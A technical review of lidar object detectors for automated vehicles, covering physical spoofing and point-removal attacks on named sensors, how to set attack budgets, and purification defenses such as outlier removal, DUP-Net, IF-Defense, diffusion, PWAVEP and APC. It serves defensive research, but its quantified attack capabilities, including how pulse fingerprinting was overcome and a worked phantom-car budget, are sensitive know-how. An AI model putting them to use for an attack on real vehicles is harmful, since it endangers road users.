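# Adversarial training, input purification and certified robustness for lidar object detectors

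## How a lidar detector works and what it means to defend it

A lidar object detector is a neural network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the measurements of a laser scanner. Many automated vehicles use lidar (light detection and ranging) to measure the distances to the surfaces around them. The detector turns those distances into a list of boxes that mark the objects, and the planning software uses that list to steer and brake. An attacker at the roadside with a laser can add false measurements or suppress true ones, and an attacker with access to the data can shift the measurements by a few centimetres. The vehicle may then brake unnecessarily or fail to brake for a real object. Some defenses change the sensor. Others clean the data before it enters the network, change how the network is trained, or prove properties of its output.

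### From laser pulse to point cloud

Most commercial lidars measure distance by time of flight, using pulses of near-infrared light at 905 nanometres (*PhantomLiDAR*, 2024). The sensor fires a pulse in a known direction, and a photodetector registers the light that bounces back from a surface, called the return. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) gives the range as r = cΔt / 2n, where c is the speed of light, Δt is the delay between pulse and return, and n is the refractive index of air, very nearly 1. The formula divides by 2 because the light travels out and back. A return from 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by 15 centimetres. An attacker who can send a false pulse into the receiver at a chosen moment can therefore choose the distance at which a false point appears.

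The range r and the direction fix a point in space. With azimuth α (the horizontal angle) and inclination φ (the vertical angle), the point's coordinates are x = r cos φ cos α, y = r cos φ sin α and z = r sin φ. The sensor also stores the intensity (the strength of the return), which depends partly on how reflective the surface is.

A spinning lidar repeats this measurement with a stack of beams as it turns. The roof lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving recordings, has 64 beams. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on that dataset, divides one full turn into about 2,651 directions, which makes some 170,000 rays per sweep, ten times a second. Rays that go into the sky return no points. The points from one sweep form a point cloud, or frame. Researchers usually test detectors on Waymo and two other datasets, nuScenes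 and KITTI. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) gives the average number of points per frame as 34,000 in nuScenes, 120,000 in KITTI and 177,000 in Waymo, whose vehicles carry five lidars. The customary round figure for a frame is 100,000 points.

Each lidar ray stops at the first solid surface it hits, so the point cloud has an empty shadow behind every car. For the same reason, a false point placed in front of a wall normally replaces the wall's own point on that ray. The cloud also becomes sparser with distance. If the 64 beams were evenly spaced over the roof lidar's 20 vertical degrees, roughly 500 rays would hit the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at 20 metres, but fewer than 60 would hit it at 60 metres. Losing 30 points would therefore hardly matter for the near car but would remove about half the points on the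 far one.

### From points to boxes

The detector outputs a list of upright boxes, each described by its centre (three coordinates), length, width, height and heading angle, together with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods for producing these boxes. They differ mainly in how the network takes in a point cloud, which has no grid and no natural order.

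Some detectors, such as PointRCNN, work on the raw points. They select a spread-out subset of the cloud, usually by repeatedly choosing the point farthest from those already chosen. They then group each selected point with its neighbours within a fixed radius and compute features from each group. This keeps the exact coordinates, but the selection is slow.

Most other detectors first sort the points into voxels, small boxes of space. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) divides a region 70.4 metres long, 80 metres wide and 4 metres high into about 1.4 million voxels, each 20 by 20 centimetres and 40 centimetres high. Typically, more than 90 per cent of them are empty. A small network summarises the points in each occupied voxel, and convolutions then combine neighbouring voxels into larger patterns. Many later voxel detectors start instead from the average position of the points in each voxel,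 so moving one point among ten shifts the average a tenth as far as moving a lone point by the same distance.

A pillar is a voxel that spans the full height of the scene. PointPillars, the best-known detector of this kind, summarises the points in each pillar and arranges the results as a flat image seen from above, which an ordinary image network can process. Pillars are fast but lose some vertical detail. With both voxels and pillars, the cell size matters to both engineers and attackers, because it affects whether a shift of, say, two centimetres leaves a point in the same cell or moves it into the next one.

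Detectors then usually use template boxes. *VoxelNet* places a car-sized template, in two orientations, at regular positions over the scene. For each template, the network computes a score and corrections to position, size and heading. This produces far more boxes than there are objects, so the detector filters them with a procedure called non-maximum suppression. It drops every box whose score is below a threshold, keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats the last two steps until every box has been kept or deleted. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this procedure for camera detectors, and many lidar detectors use it too.

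The confidence threshold is a compromise even without an attacker. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 removes some phantom objects, but it also removes a distant pedestrian detected from twelve points with a score of 0.4.

### Scoring the boxes

A predicted box is usually judged by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Sun and colleagues require an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. Even a small position error can fail the vehicle threshold. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a predicted box of the right size that sits half a metre too far forward still has an IoU of 0.8. If the box sits half a metre too far to the side, the IoU is about 0.57, and the benchmark counts the car as missed. nuScenes avoids this sensitivity by matching boxes on the distance between their centres,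 with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes.

A box that matches an object of its class is a true positive, a box that matches nothing is a false positive, and an object without a matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, and recall is the share of objects found. If a frame holds three cars and one pedestrian, and three of the detector's five boxes match, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Both change with the score threshold, so average precision (AP) is calculated as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes. The mAP ratio is mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean data, so a detector that falls from 60 to 45 has a ratio of 0.75. A miss at 8 metres lowers mAP about as much as a miss at 70, which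 is one reason researchers also report attack success rates.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve their aim. In *ATLAS*, an injection succeeds if some predicted box overlaps the phantom's intended box with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a removal succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the target that well. This strict threshold lowers the ASR for injection and raises it for removal. If the best-matching box has an IoU of only 0.6, an injected phantom counts as a failed attack, although a vehicle would probably brake for it, and a real car counts as hidden.

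### Three ways to change a cloud

An attacker can do three things to a set of points X, and they combine freely.

- Perturbation moves existing points: each pᵢ becomes pᵢ + δᵢ, with no shift δᵢ longer than a bound ε. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing lidar models, uses bounds of 5, 7 and 10 centimetres.
- Injection adds a set of false points, normally to make a phantom: an object in the detector's output for which only false points stand.
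- Removal deletes points, normally to hide an object.

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) calls injection "attachment" and removal "detachment". Perturbation and injection can each cause either of the two failures that matter on the road, a phantom object or a missed one. Injection can cause a missed object because a false point nearer to the sensor can displace the true point on its ray, and because a few stray points beside a car can distort its box. Perturbation is the least physically realistic of the three operations. Lasers at the roadside add or suppress returns, whereas a separate, well-chosen shift for each of 100,000 points is mostly a mathematical convenience, though a very useful one for training and proofs.

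Any claim that a defense works needs an attack budget, which states how many points the attacker may add, delete or move, how far, where, and for how many frames. The number of points means little by itself because their effect depends on where they are. One per cent of a 100,000-point frame is 1,000 points. Deleting them evenly across the scene would have little effect, but deleting them from one place could remove every point on the car at 20 metres, which has about half that many. What an attacker can do with real equipment has to be measured.

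### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the detector's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute which direction of movement for each point most increases the detector's error. The attacker moves each point a small step in that direction, pulls back any point that has gone beyond ε, and repeats. *LiDAR-SHIELD* runs 40 such steps. Black-box attackers don't have the architecture or weights, but some can send the detector inputs and observe its outputs. One such attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD* uses a genetic algorithm to place 20 points within half a metre of the target's box, with at most 1,000 queries per target. The roadside attacker in *ATLAS* has even less access and relies on the sensor's publicly known scan patterns.

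*AuxBlocks* (2019) distinguishes a static attacker, who knows the model but is unaware of any defense, from an adaptive attacker, who knows both the model and the defense. For example, a filter that deletes isolated points removes most of the false points that a static attacker scatters, but an adaptive attacker can get the same points past the filter by placing them in tight clumps. Testing the filter only against the static attack therefore reveals very little about how well it protects the detector.

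*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises defenders to assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the defense. Robustness to such an attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. The defender may not keep the algorithm secret, but may keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh for each input, since no attacker could know them in advance.

### Withstanding attacks and proving that none exists

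An empirical defense is one that has withstood the attacks its testers tried. Adversarial training is the standard case. In the form that Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give, it chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

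Here B(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can make from the clean input x, f_θ is the network, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack algorithm approximates it. A better algorithm may later find a point in B(x) with a higher loss.

A certified defense proves that, for a given input x, the output stays the same for every x′ in B(x). This proof, called a certificate, holds against adaptive attackers without further testing because it covers every input they could produce within the budget. Each certificate applies to only one input and does not cover attacks that exceed the budget. It also does not guarantee that the output is correct, since a detector that misses a pedestrian on clean data can be certified to miss her under every attack in the budget. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the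 test inputs for which the output is both correct and certified. Many certificates rely on random sampling and hold with a stated high probability.

Both kinds of defense were first developed for classifiers. Detectors are harder to defend, partly because they have more outputs to protect. The early point-cloud classifiers took about 1,000 points from a single object, such as a chair, and a defense only had to keep that object's one label correct. In the frame with three cars and a pedestrian, a defense has to preserve four boxes, each with the right class, roughly the right position and a score above the threshold. It also has to protect the empty space. The area that *VoxelNet* covers measures 5,632 square metres, enough for about 900 car-sized footprints, nearly all of them empty. At each empty footprint the detector implicitly outputs "no object here", and that answer has to hold as well.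 If just one empty footprint in a thousand were vulnerable, a frame would contain about one on average, which is enough for an attacker who can reach it. All of these outputs have to hold again in the next frame, a tenth of a second later.

The boxes also affect one another. A false box with a high score can delete a true one through non-maximum suppression, and an extra detection lengthens the list, so comparing the outputs for two versions of a scene takes care. Chiang and colleagues had to solve that problem before they could certify anything. A proof may also cover only one of the two failures. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), a camera defense, guarantees that an attack with one printed patch cannot hide a certified object without raising an alarm, but it gives no corresponding guarantee against phantoms. Xiang and Mittal started with hidden objects because, they argue, an automated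 vehicle that mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian can still stop, while one that misses the car may hit it.

Defenses on the learning side fall into three families. Purification changes the cloud before detection to delete false points, restore missing ones or undo shifts. Adversarial training trains the detector on attacked clouds and leaves the input unchanged at detection time. Certified methods, most of them based on smoothing, run the model on many random variants of one input and combine the outputs by vote or median. They then use the agreement among the outputs to calculate how large an attack the result is guaranteed to withstand.

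## Setting the attack budget from physical experiments

Experiments on real lidars, which began in 2015, give the best guide to how large an attack a defense has to withstand. Most have used the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar with 16 beams, and until recently nearly all took place within 15 metres.

### How many false points

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, trace how the number of false points an attacker could inject on the VLP-16 grew. In 2017 an attacker could place about 10 at chosen distances. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reached about 60, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) about 200. Later papers adopted 200 as the standard capability and assumed that the attacker could arrange those points in any shape, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

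A car close ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so 200 points cannot imitate one. Early attackers therefore had to search for small patterns that a detector would mistake for a car. Better equipment made that search unnecessary. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) replayed points recorded from real objects, and the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) gives its maximum as 4,200 points. Sato and colleagues injected 6,575 points into a VLP-16 from 6 metres away, or 98.6 per cent of the points in a sector 83.4 degrees wide. The count fell only slightly over the distances tested and was still 6,131 at 10 metres. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on vehicle localization, rounds the 6-metre result to 99 per cent of the points within 83 degrees, or about 7,000.

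Sato and colleagues also drew text, a person and a car in the point cloud, the first clear demonstration of shape control. However, individual points missed their intended positions by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between frames. Both errors run along the ray, because the sensor alone sets the direction of each measurement.

*PhantomLiDAR* used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser and injected more than 16,000 controllable points into a VLP-16. It reports fewer than 3,000 points for the best laser attack "under the same rotation speed", less than half of what Sato and colleagues measured. Rotation speed probably explains the gap, because a lidar that fires at a steady rate records fewer points per turn when it spins faster. The 2023 measurements imply about 29,000 points for a full turn. A point count should therefore always come with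 the sensor's rotation speed or its total points per frame.

Most of these counts come from stationary sensors. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) drove a car at up to 60 km/h along a private road past a roadside device that could track it from 110 metres. They injected a phantom wall at a fixed place on the road into the data from a VLP-32c, a 32-beam sensor. At 60 km/h the wall had on average 248 points when the car was 50 to 60 metres from it, 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres, 676 at 10 to 20 metres, and 410 within the last 10 metres. The 676 points spanned 6.6 degrees and were roughly a tenth of the stationary VLP-16 count, but still enough for a car-sized object.

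| Experiment | Sensor | False points per frame | Distance | Control of shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack with chosen distances, 2017 | VLP-16 | about 10 | up to 5 m | very limited |
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | VLP-16 | about 200 | up to 5 m | assumed |
| *PLA-LiDAR* | two models | up to 4,200 | up to 15 m | recorded shapes |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | VLP-16 | 6,575 | 6 m | demonstrated |
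| *PhantomLiDAR* | VLP-16 | over 16,000 | 5 m in a test of hiding an object | controllable points |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | VLP-32c at 60 km/h | 676 | 10–20 m from car to phantom | a wall |

The last two laser results in the table do not combine neatly, because shape control at close range and several hundred points at driving speed were measured on different sensors. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so its false points arrive in pairs at equal distances. This pattern fits a flat wall better than the curved rear of a car.

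### How many real points disappear

Sato and colleagues introduced a removal attack in 2023 that swamps the sensor with rapid false pulses and needs no knowledge of the scan pattern. It displaced 78 per cent of the points across 86 degrees on the VLP-16, but only 2.1 per cent on the Hesai XT32, which uses pulse fingerprinting. The XT32 sends each measurement as a pair of pulses and rejects returns whose spacing does not match.

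In 2025 Sato and colleagues overcame fingerprinting by concentrating the attack on the sector that contains the target. They measured the share of points removed on two fingerprinting sensors in static tests:

| Width of the attacked sector | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai AT128 | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Hesai XT32 | 97% | 96% | 78% | 58% | 47% | 38% |

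The common summary that lasers remove 90 to 100 per cent of points comes from the AT128 row, which also supplies the removal rates in the *ATLAS* benchmark. The XT32 row is less alarming because the removal rate falls as the attacked sector widens. Multiplying each rate by its width gives about 19 degrees' worth of points at 20 degrees and about 23 at every width from 30 to 60. The laser overheats, so the attacker could remove only a nearly fixed number of points from that sensor, however wide the sector. Twenty degrees is still enough to hide one car or pedestrian.

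The attack's success also depends on distance. In driving tests at 60 km/h, the unconcentrated attack removed all of a pedestrian's points from a Livox Horizon at 30 to 60 metres, 97 per cent at 20 to 30 metres, 93 per cent at 10 to 20 metres, and 87 per cent in the last 10 metres. Sato and colleagues estimate that at least 95 per cent must be removed before the detector reliably fails to detect the pedestrian, a level the attack reached only beyond 20 metres.

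The distance figures for the concentrated attack are harder to interpret. The attack starts only when the attacker's receiver catches the lidar's beam, so it misses some sweeps. Against an AT128 at 60 km/h, the pedestrian went undetected in every frame beyond 40 metres but in only half of the frames at 20 to 30 metres. Without an attack, however, the same detector found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of frames at 20 to 30 metres. It is therefore unclear how many of the misses at that distance the attack caused. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless average these success rates over the vehicle speeds and use them in *ATLAS* as the probability that the attack fires, so the benchmark has the same problem.

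Duration hardly limits the attacker. Sato and colleagues kept up a removal attack on a stationary AT128 lidar for more than 100 seconds, which is about 1,000 frames at ten frames a second.

### Newer sensors

Timing randomization, which unpredictably varies when each laser pulse fires, makes shaped injection virtually impossible but reduces removal much less. The attacker can no longer time signals to match the pulses, so false points land at the wrong distances. In the 2023 measurements, the weakest randomization, on the Robosense Helios, scattered these points with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the strongest scattered them by as much as 191 metres. Sato and colleagues compared injection on seven lidars and could inject a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes another attack on localization, which also depends on a known scan pattern, and recommends pulse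 randomization as a countermeasure.

Raw counts of false points can mislead because they don't show how much control the attacker had. The Livox Horizon, which randomizes its timing, took 19,182 false points, more than any other sensor in the comparison, but the attacker could not control how far away they appeared. It also lost 80 per cent of its real points in the attacked sector. The budget for a vehicle whose lidar randomizes its timing should therefore allow a full removal attack and false points scattered as noise. Phantom objects with a chosen shape belong in the budget for older sensors and for any sensor whose randomization is untested.

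### Additions, deletions and modifications

These measurements describe what happened to a sensor, whereas a defense needs to know what happened to a set of points. The two are easiest to connect one ray at a time. In its usual mode a lidar records at most one point per ray, so *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* restricts injected points to the sensor's own rays. An attack can then change a ray in three ways:

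- Addition: the ray had no return and now has a false one.
- Deletion: the ray had a real return and now has none.
- Modification: the ray had a real return and now has a false one at another distance.

A phantom in front of a wall replaces the wall's points one for one, so the number of points in the frame stays the same. If the wall is at 30 metres and the phantom at 17.5, each replaced point has in effect moved 12.5 metres towards the sensor. If the phantom is against open sky, its rays would otherwise have produced no returns, so every false point adds to the number of points in the frame.

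So the same phantom can have two different budgets depending on the scenery behind it. Let A, D and M be the numbers of additions, deletions and modifications in one frame. If the clean cloud X has n points, the attacked cloud X′ has n + A − D. The number of points that appear in only one of the two clouds is

A + D + 2M

because each modification takes one point out of the set and puts another in. A defense that allows 500 changed points may mean 500 modifications, or it may count additions and deletions separately and reach its limit after 250. Papers do not always make clear which they mean, and the difference is a factor of two.

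*ATLAS* applies fixed rules when it inserts a phantom. A false point nearer than every real return on its ray replaces them, except that in 1 per cent of cases the nearest real return is kept as a second echo. A false point behind every real return is discarded. This second rule favours the defender. According to Sato and colleagues, the attack overpowers the legitimate pulse, and their model of removal moves real points nearer or farther away. A budget based on their model should let a modified point move in either direction along its ray.

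The term "removal" is also imprecise, because rapid false pulses give a return a random distance rather than simply erasing it. In the model of Sato and colleagues, at the setting they chose, that distance is uniformly distributed between zero and 150 metres. A VLP-16 discards anything beyond 100 metres, so about a third of the affected points become deletions. The rest become modifications, scattered through the sector at false positions as noise. For the 5,358 points that the attack displaced on that sensor, this would mean roughly 1,800 deletions and roughly 3,500 modifications.

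*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes what remains after jamming as nearly random noise, in which individual false points look like real ones. Preprocessing can still remove much of this noise as isolated points, so Nagata and colleagues simulated removal twice, once with the noise and once as plain deletion. A defender should do the same, because a filter placed before the detector turns modifications into deletions. An older removal attack produces pure deletions without any filter by moving returns so close to the sensor that the sensor discards them.

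### The budgets usual in papers

Many papers on defenses use much simpler budgets that do not resemble the laser experiments. Some let the attacker shift every point by at most 0.5 to 10 centimetres, and others drop about 2 per cent of the points at random.

A shift bound of 10 centimetres is more than a hundred times too small for the phantom in front of the wall, whose points move 12.5 metres. It also covers far too wide an angle, since it applies all around the vehicle, whereas the widest laser attack on the VLP-16 covered about 100 degrees. Electromagnetic interference matches the size of the bound better, since *PhantomLiDAR* produced range errors of up to 10 centimetres. But those errors run only along the rays, while the usual bound allows shifts in any direction.

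Randomly dropping 2 per cent of the points spreads the loss over the whole scene, so a car with 500 points would lose only about 10. A removal attack on a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high would cover about 7,500 rays of a 64-beam lidar like Waymo's, if the beams were evenly spaced. At the AT128's removal rate, a car in that sector would lose all 500 points.

### A worked example: a phantom car

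A roadside attacker might use 500 points per frame to make a phantom car appear 15 to 20 metres ahead for 3 seconds. In *ATLAS*, Zhang and colleagues place phantoms at the same distance for 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds. They class attacks with 300 to 500 points as medium and those with 500 to 1,000 as hard. A 64-beam lidar would record roughly 500 points from a real car at that distance.

Even when the road ahead is empty, usually only some of the 500 points should be entered as additions, because the others replace returns from the road surface. Suppose the lidar sits 2 metres above a flat road and the phantom, 17.5 metres away, is 1.5 metres tall. Every ray that meets the phantom slopes downwards, so without the phantom it would have continued to the road. A ray that crosses the phantom 1 metre above the ground would have reached the road at 35 metres, and one that crosses it at 1.3 metres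 would have reached it at 50. If the sensor receives no returns from asphalt beyond 50 metres, only the points in the top 20 centimetres of the phantom are additions. If the points are spread evenly over its height, that is about 70 of the 500.

| Entry | Budget for one frame |
|---|---|
| Points added | about 70; up to 500 if nothing behind the phantom returns a pulse |
| Points modified | about 430; up to 500 if every ray had a return |
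| Points deleted | 0 |
| Size of the modifications | near zero at the phantom's base, 10.5 m halfway up, over 30 m near the top |
| Sector | 7° wide and 6° high |
| Placement error | about 10 cm per point, plus about 35 cm for the whole pattern |
| Number of frames | 30 in succession |
| Sensor | predictable pulse timing |

Suppose an attacker injects 500 returns into a 100,000-point frame, and about 430 of them replace existing returns. The frame grows by about 70 points, and about 930 points appear in only one of the original and attacked clouds. The attacker has altered about half a per cent of the frame. The split between additions and modifications depends on the scenery, which the defender doesn't control, so a careful budget allows any split that totals 500. It sets deletions to zero because the attacker removes only the returns they replace.

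The budget also needs an entry for the vehicle's speed. A phantom fixed to the road stays between 15 and 20 metres ahead for 3 seconds only if the vehicle moves at 6 km/h or less, for example in a queue. At 60 km/h the vehicle covers 50 metres in that time, so the phantom has to move with it or begin much farther away. The 2025 measurements support a fixed phantom of at least 500 points from about 50 metres down to about 10. At 60 km/h the vehicle crosses that stretch in 2.4 seconds, so the budget would be 24 frames. The distance, the sector and the split between additions and modifications would change in each frame.

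## Cleaning the point cloud before detection

Purification appeals mainly because it leaves the detector unchanged, so an engineer can put the same filter in front of several networks without retraining them. The methods range from deleting points at random to using neural networks to reconstruct the whole cloud. Researchers designed most of them for classifiers that label one object at a time, and for attacks that shift or scatter points by small amounts. Most would probably fail to remove a 500-point phantom car.

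### Deleting suspicious points

Random sampling discards a random share of the points and passes on the rest. It helps when an attack depends on an exact arrangement of points. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, ran eleven attacks on PointNet, an early point-cloud classifier, and random sampling raised its average accuracy from 6.0 to 55.7 per cent. A phantom doesn't need an exact arrangement. Keeping 95 per cent of a frame leaves about 475 of the phantom's 500 points. Keeping 10 per cent leaves 50, but it also leaves fewer than 6 on a real car at 60 metres. (Certificates for classifiers use sampling as heavy as this, though for the sake of a proof.)

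Statistical outlier removal is more selective. For each point i, the filter computes d̄ᵢ, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. It then takes the average μ and the standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud, and drops every point for which

d̄ᵢ > μ + ασ

where the engineer chooses k and α. Suppose that in some frame μ is 20 centimetres and σ is 30, with k = 8 and α = 2. The threshold is then 80 centimetres. A stray point hanging in the air 3 metres from the nearest surface has a mean distance of at least 3 metres, so the filter deletes it.

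The phantom's 500 points cover the rear of a car, 1.8 by 1.5 metres, which works out to one point per 54 square centimetres and a spacing of about 7 centimetres. On a square grid, four of a point's eight nearest neighbours lie at that distance and four lie diagonally, so the mean distance is about 9 centimetres. The laser's placement errors of about 10 centimetres could push neighbouring points up to 20 centimetres apart in depth, but that would raise the mean to only about 22 centimetres, and the phantom would still pass easily.

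Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to delete the phantom would also delete distant real cars. A real car at 60 metres returns fewer than 60 points, and if they are evenly spread, their mean distance is about 26 centimetres, so the car would be deleted before the phantom. The rule removes only isolated points, so it misses a phantom as dense as a real car.

Attackers who only shift points have also learned to keep them close to their neighbours. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PWAVEP* that outlier removal has become less effective as attacks have developed. In tests by Jung and colleagues, DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours, scored 87.8 per cent behind the filter against a plain shifting attack, but only 31.7 per cent against one that penalises distance between neighbouring points.

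An attacker can also target the filter itself, but deleting a point is a yes-or-no step that gradients do not pass through. Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense for 3D Point Cloud Classification*, got around this by replacing the filter with a linear approximation. They optimised the attack on the unfiltered and filtered clouds together so that the classifier would fail on both. The attack doesn't need the filter's exact settings, and it also works against DUP-Net, which starts with the same filter.

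### Rebuilding the surface

DUP-Net adds a second stage to outlier removal. After the filter deletes suspicious points, an upsampling network inserts new points between the remaining ones, which restores detail that the attacker or the filter removed.

IF-Defense goes further and estimates the surface the points came from. It uses an implicit function, a network that represents a shape by predicting whether any given location in space is inside or outside the object. The defense then moves the points over many iterations until they fit that surface. This worked well on clean synthetic shapes. In tests by Jung and colleagues on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-modelled objects, PointNet's average accuracy under attack was 72.3 per cent with DUP-Net and 80.6 per cent with IF-Defense.

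Both methods depend heavily on the point clouds looking as expected. DUP-Net lowered DGCNN's accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects from 90.1 to 54.2 per cent, but PointNet's by only about two percentage points. IF-Defense failed on ScanObjectNN, a set of real scans with noise and missing parts, where it cut PointNet's accuracy from 80.4 to 43.3 per cent even without an attack. Lidar clouds are less complete than these scans because a single sensor captures only the near side of each object.

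### Adding noise and removing it

PointDP and Ada3Diff purify with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise back into data. The forward half of the process needs no learning. At each step t it shrinks the cloud slightly and adds Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here βₜ sets how much noise the step adds. After enough steps, nothing of the original remains. A purifier stops earlier, when the noise hides the attacker's small shifts but the object's outline survives. The network then reverses the process, removing the noise step by step, and the result resembles the clean objects in its training data. *PCLD* (2024) applies the same idea inside the classifier, denoising the features that the layers compute instead of the input points.

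The amount of noise to add is a compromise. More noise hides larger attacks, but it also hides more of the object, so the network has to fill in more missing detail. Noise of 10 centimetres would cover a 2-centimetre shift but would hardly change the outline of a phantom car 1.8 metres wide. The denoiser would probably restore the phantom as faithfully as a real car, because a plausible car fits the street scenes it was trained on.

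### Two methods from 2026

PWAVEP needs no training. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the result as a graph, with an adjacency matrix A that records the links and a diagonal matrix D that counts them. The matrix L = D − A, the graph Laplacian, then measures how rough the cloud is. If h holds one coordinate of every point, such as its height, then

hᵀLh = Σ (hᵢ − hⱼ)²

where the sum runs over linked pairs. Smooth surfaces give small values and jitter gives large ones. The eigenvectors of L separate the two in the way that a Fourier transform separates bass from treble, and each eigenvalue λ acts as a frequency.

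Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will change the point cloud at high frequencies. They measure visibility by earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other. For shifts of a given total energy, their upper bound on that distance falls as 1/√λ, where λ is the frequency, because neighbouring shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out. An ordinary frequency filter would blur the whole object, so their defence, PWAVEP, uses wavelets, which are local in both frequency and space. It scores each point by how strongly the classifier's loss responds to the point's wavelet coefficients and by how sparse its surroundings are. It then deletes the points with the highest scores, smooths those in the middle group, and leaves the rest unchanged.

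Their main result is that accuracy on attacked objects rose from near zero to 97 per cent, while accuracy on clean objects fell by about 1 per cent. But the argument behind the method does not apply well to laser attacks. Nobody looks at the point cloud while the vehicle is driving, so the attacker has no reason to be subtle. A phantom car is also a smooth surface, with most of its energy in the low frequencies that the method is meant to protect.

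APC learns the correction directly. A small network uses each point's neighbours and the overall shape to predict a three-dimensional shift for every point, which the defense adds to the attacked cloud. Jung and colleagues trained it on pairs of clean and attacked objects to produce corrected clouds that lie close to the clean ones, give similar features inside the classifier, and get the right label. They used three kinds of attack in training. With the amount of data held fixed, average accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 75.5 per cent after training on one kind to 82.2 after two and 84.7 after three.

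The table gives their results for PointNet, averaged over eleven attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on ScanObjectNN. Each object in both test sets has 1,024 points.

| Defense | ModelNet40, attacked | ModelNet40, clean | ScanObjectNN, attacked | ScanObjectNN, clean | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 87.6% | 9.4% | 80.4% | – |
| Random sampling | 55.7% | 86.1% | 61.2% | 78.3% | – |
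| Outlier removal | 65.8% | 86.3% | 69.4% | 79.7% | – |
| DUP-Net | 72.3% | 85.5% | 71.6% | 79.1% | 0.3 s |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% | 84.8% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 3.2 s |
| APC | 84.7% | 86.6% | 76.1% | 80.6% | 0.002 s |

APC is clearly the best of these on both sets, and it is also fast. But the comparison favours it, because it was trained on three of the attacks in each test, and because it runs outlier removal on its input first, so its score includes that filter's contribution. It also works less well with other classifiers than the table suggests. When Jung and colleagues trained it with PointNet++, a successor of PointNet, and then put it in front of PointNet, it averaged 77.2 per cent on ModelNet40, below IF-Defense.

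The 97 per cent for PWAVEP is not comparable with the other results. It is higher than the clean accuracy of every classifier that Jung and colleagues tested on ModelNet40, so it presumably comes from an easier test.

More importantly, the attacks in the table target the classifier and ignore the purifier in front of it, so the scores only measure robustness against an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. Ma and colleagues had already shown with outlier removal how much an attacker gains by accounting for the defense.

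### One object against a whole street

Very little of this applies directly to a driving frame of about 100,000 points. Five hundred false points would make up half the object in a ModelNet40 cloud but only 0.5% of a driving frame, where they barely change any statistic computed over the whole cloud.

A second difference is density. Points on a ModelNet40 object are evenly spaced, so a single threshold on the distance between points suits all of these objects. On the rear of a car, the spacing roughly triples as the car's range from the sensor increases from 20 to 60 metres. A filter could scale its threshold with range to keep more of the points on far objects, but it would also keep the phantom, which has the right density for its range.

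Computing time is also limited, to a tenth of a second per frame. If run time grew in proportion to the number of points, IF-Defense would need about five minutes for a frame, DUP-Net about 29 seconds and APC about 0.2 seconds. A good parallel implementation would be faster than these estimates, but only APC's estimate is close to the limit. Some run times grow faster than the number of points. The exact decomposition behind PWAVEP takes time proportional to the cube of that number, so going from 1,024 points to 100,000 would multiply the computation by about 930,000. Li and colleagues avoid the decomposition with a polynomial approximation.

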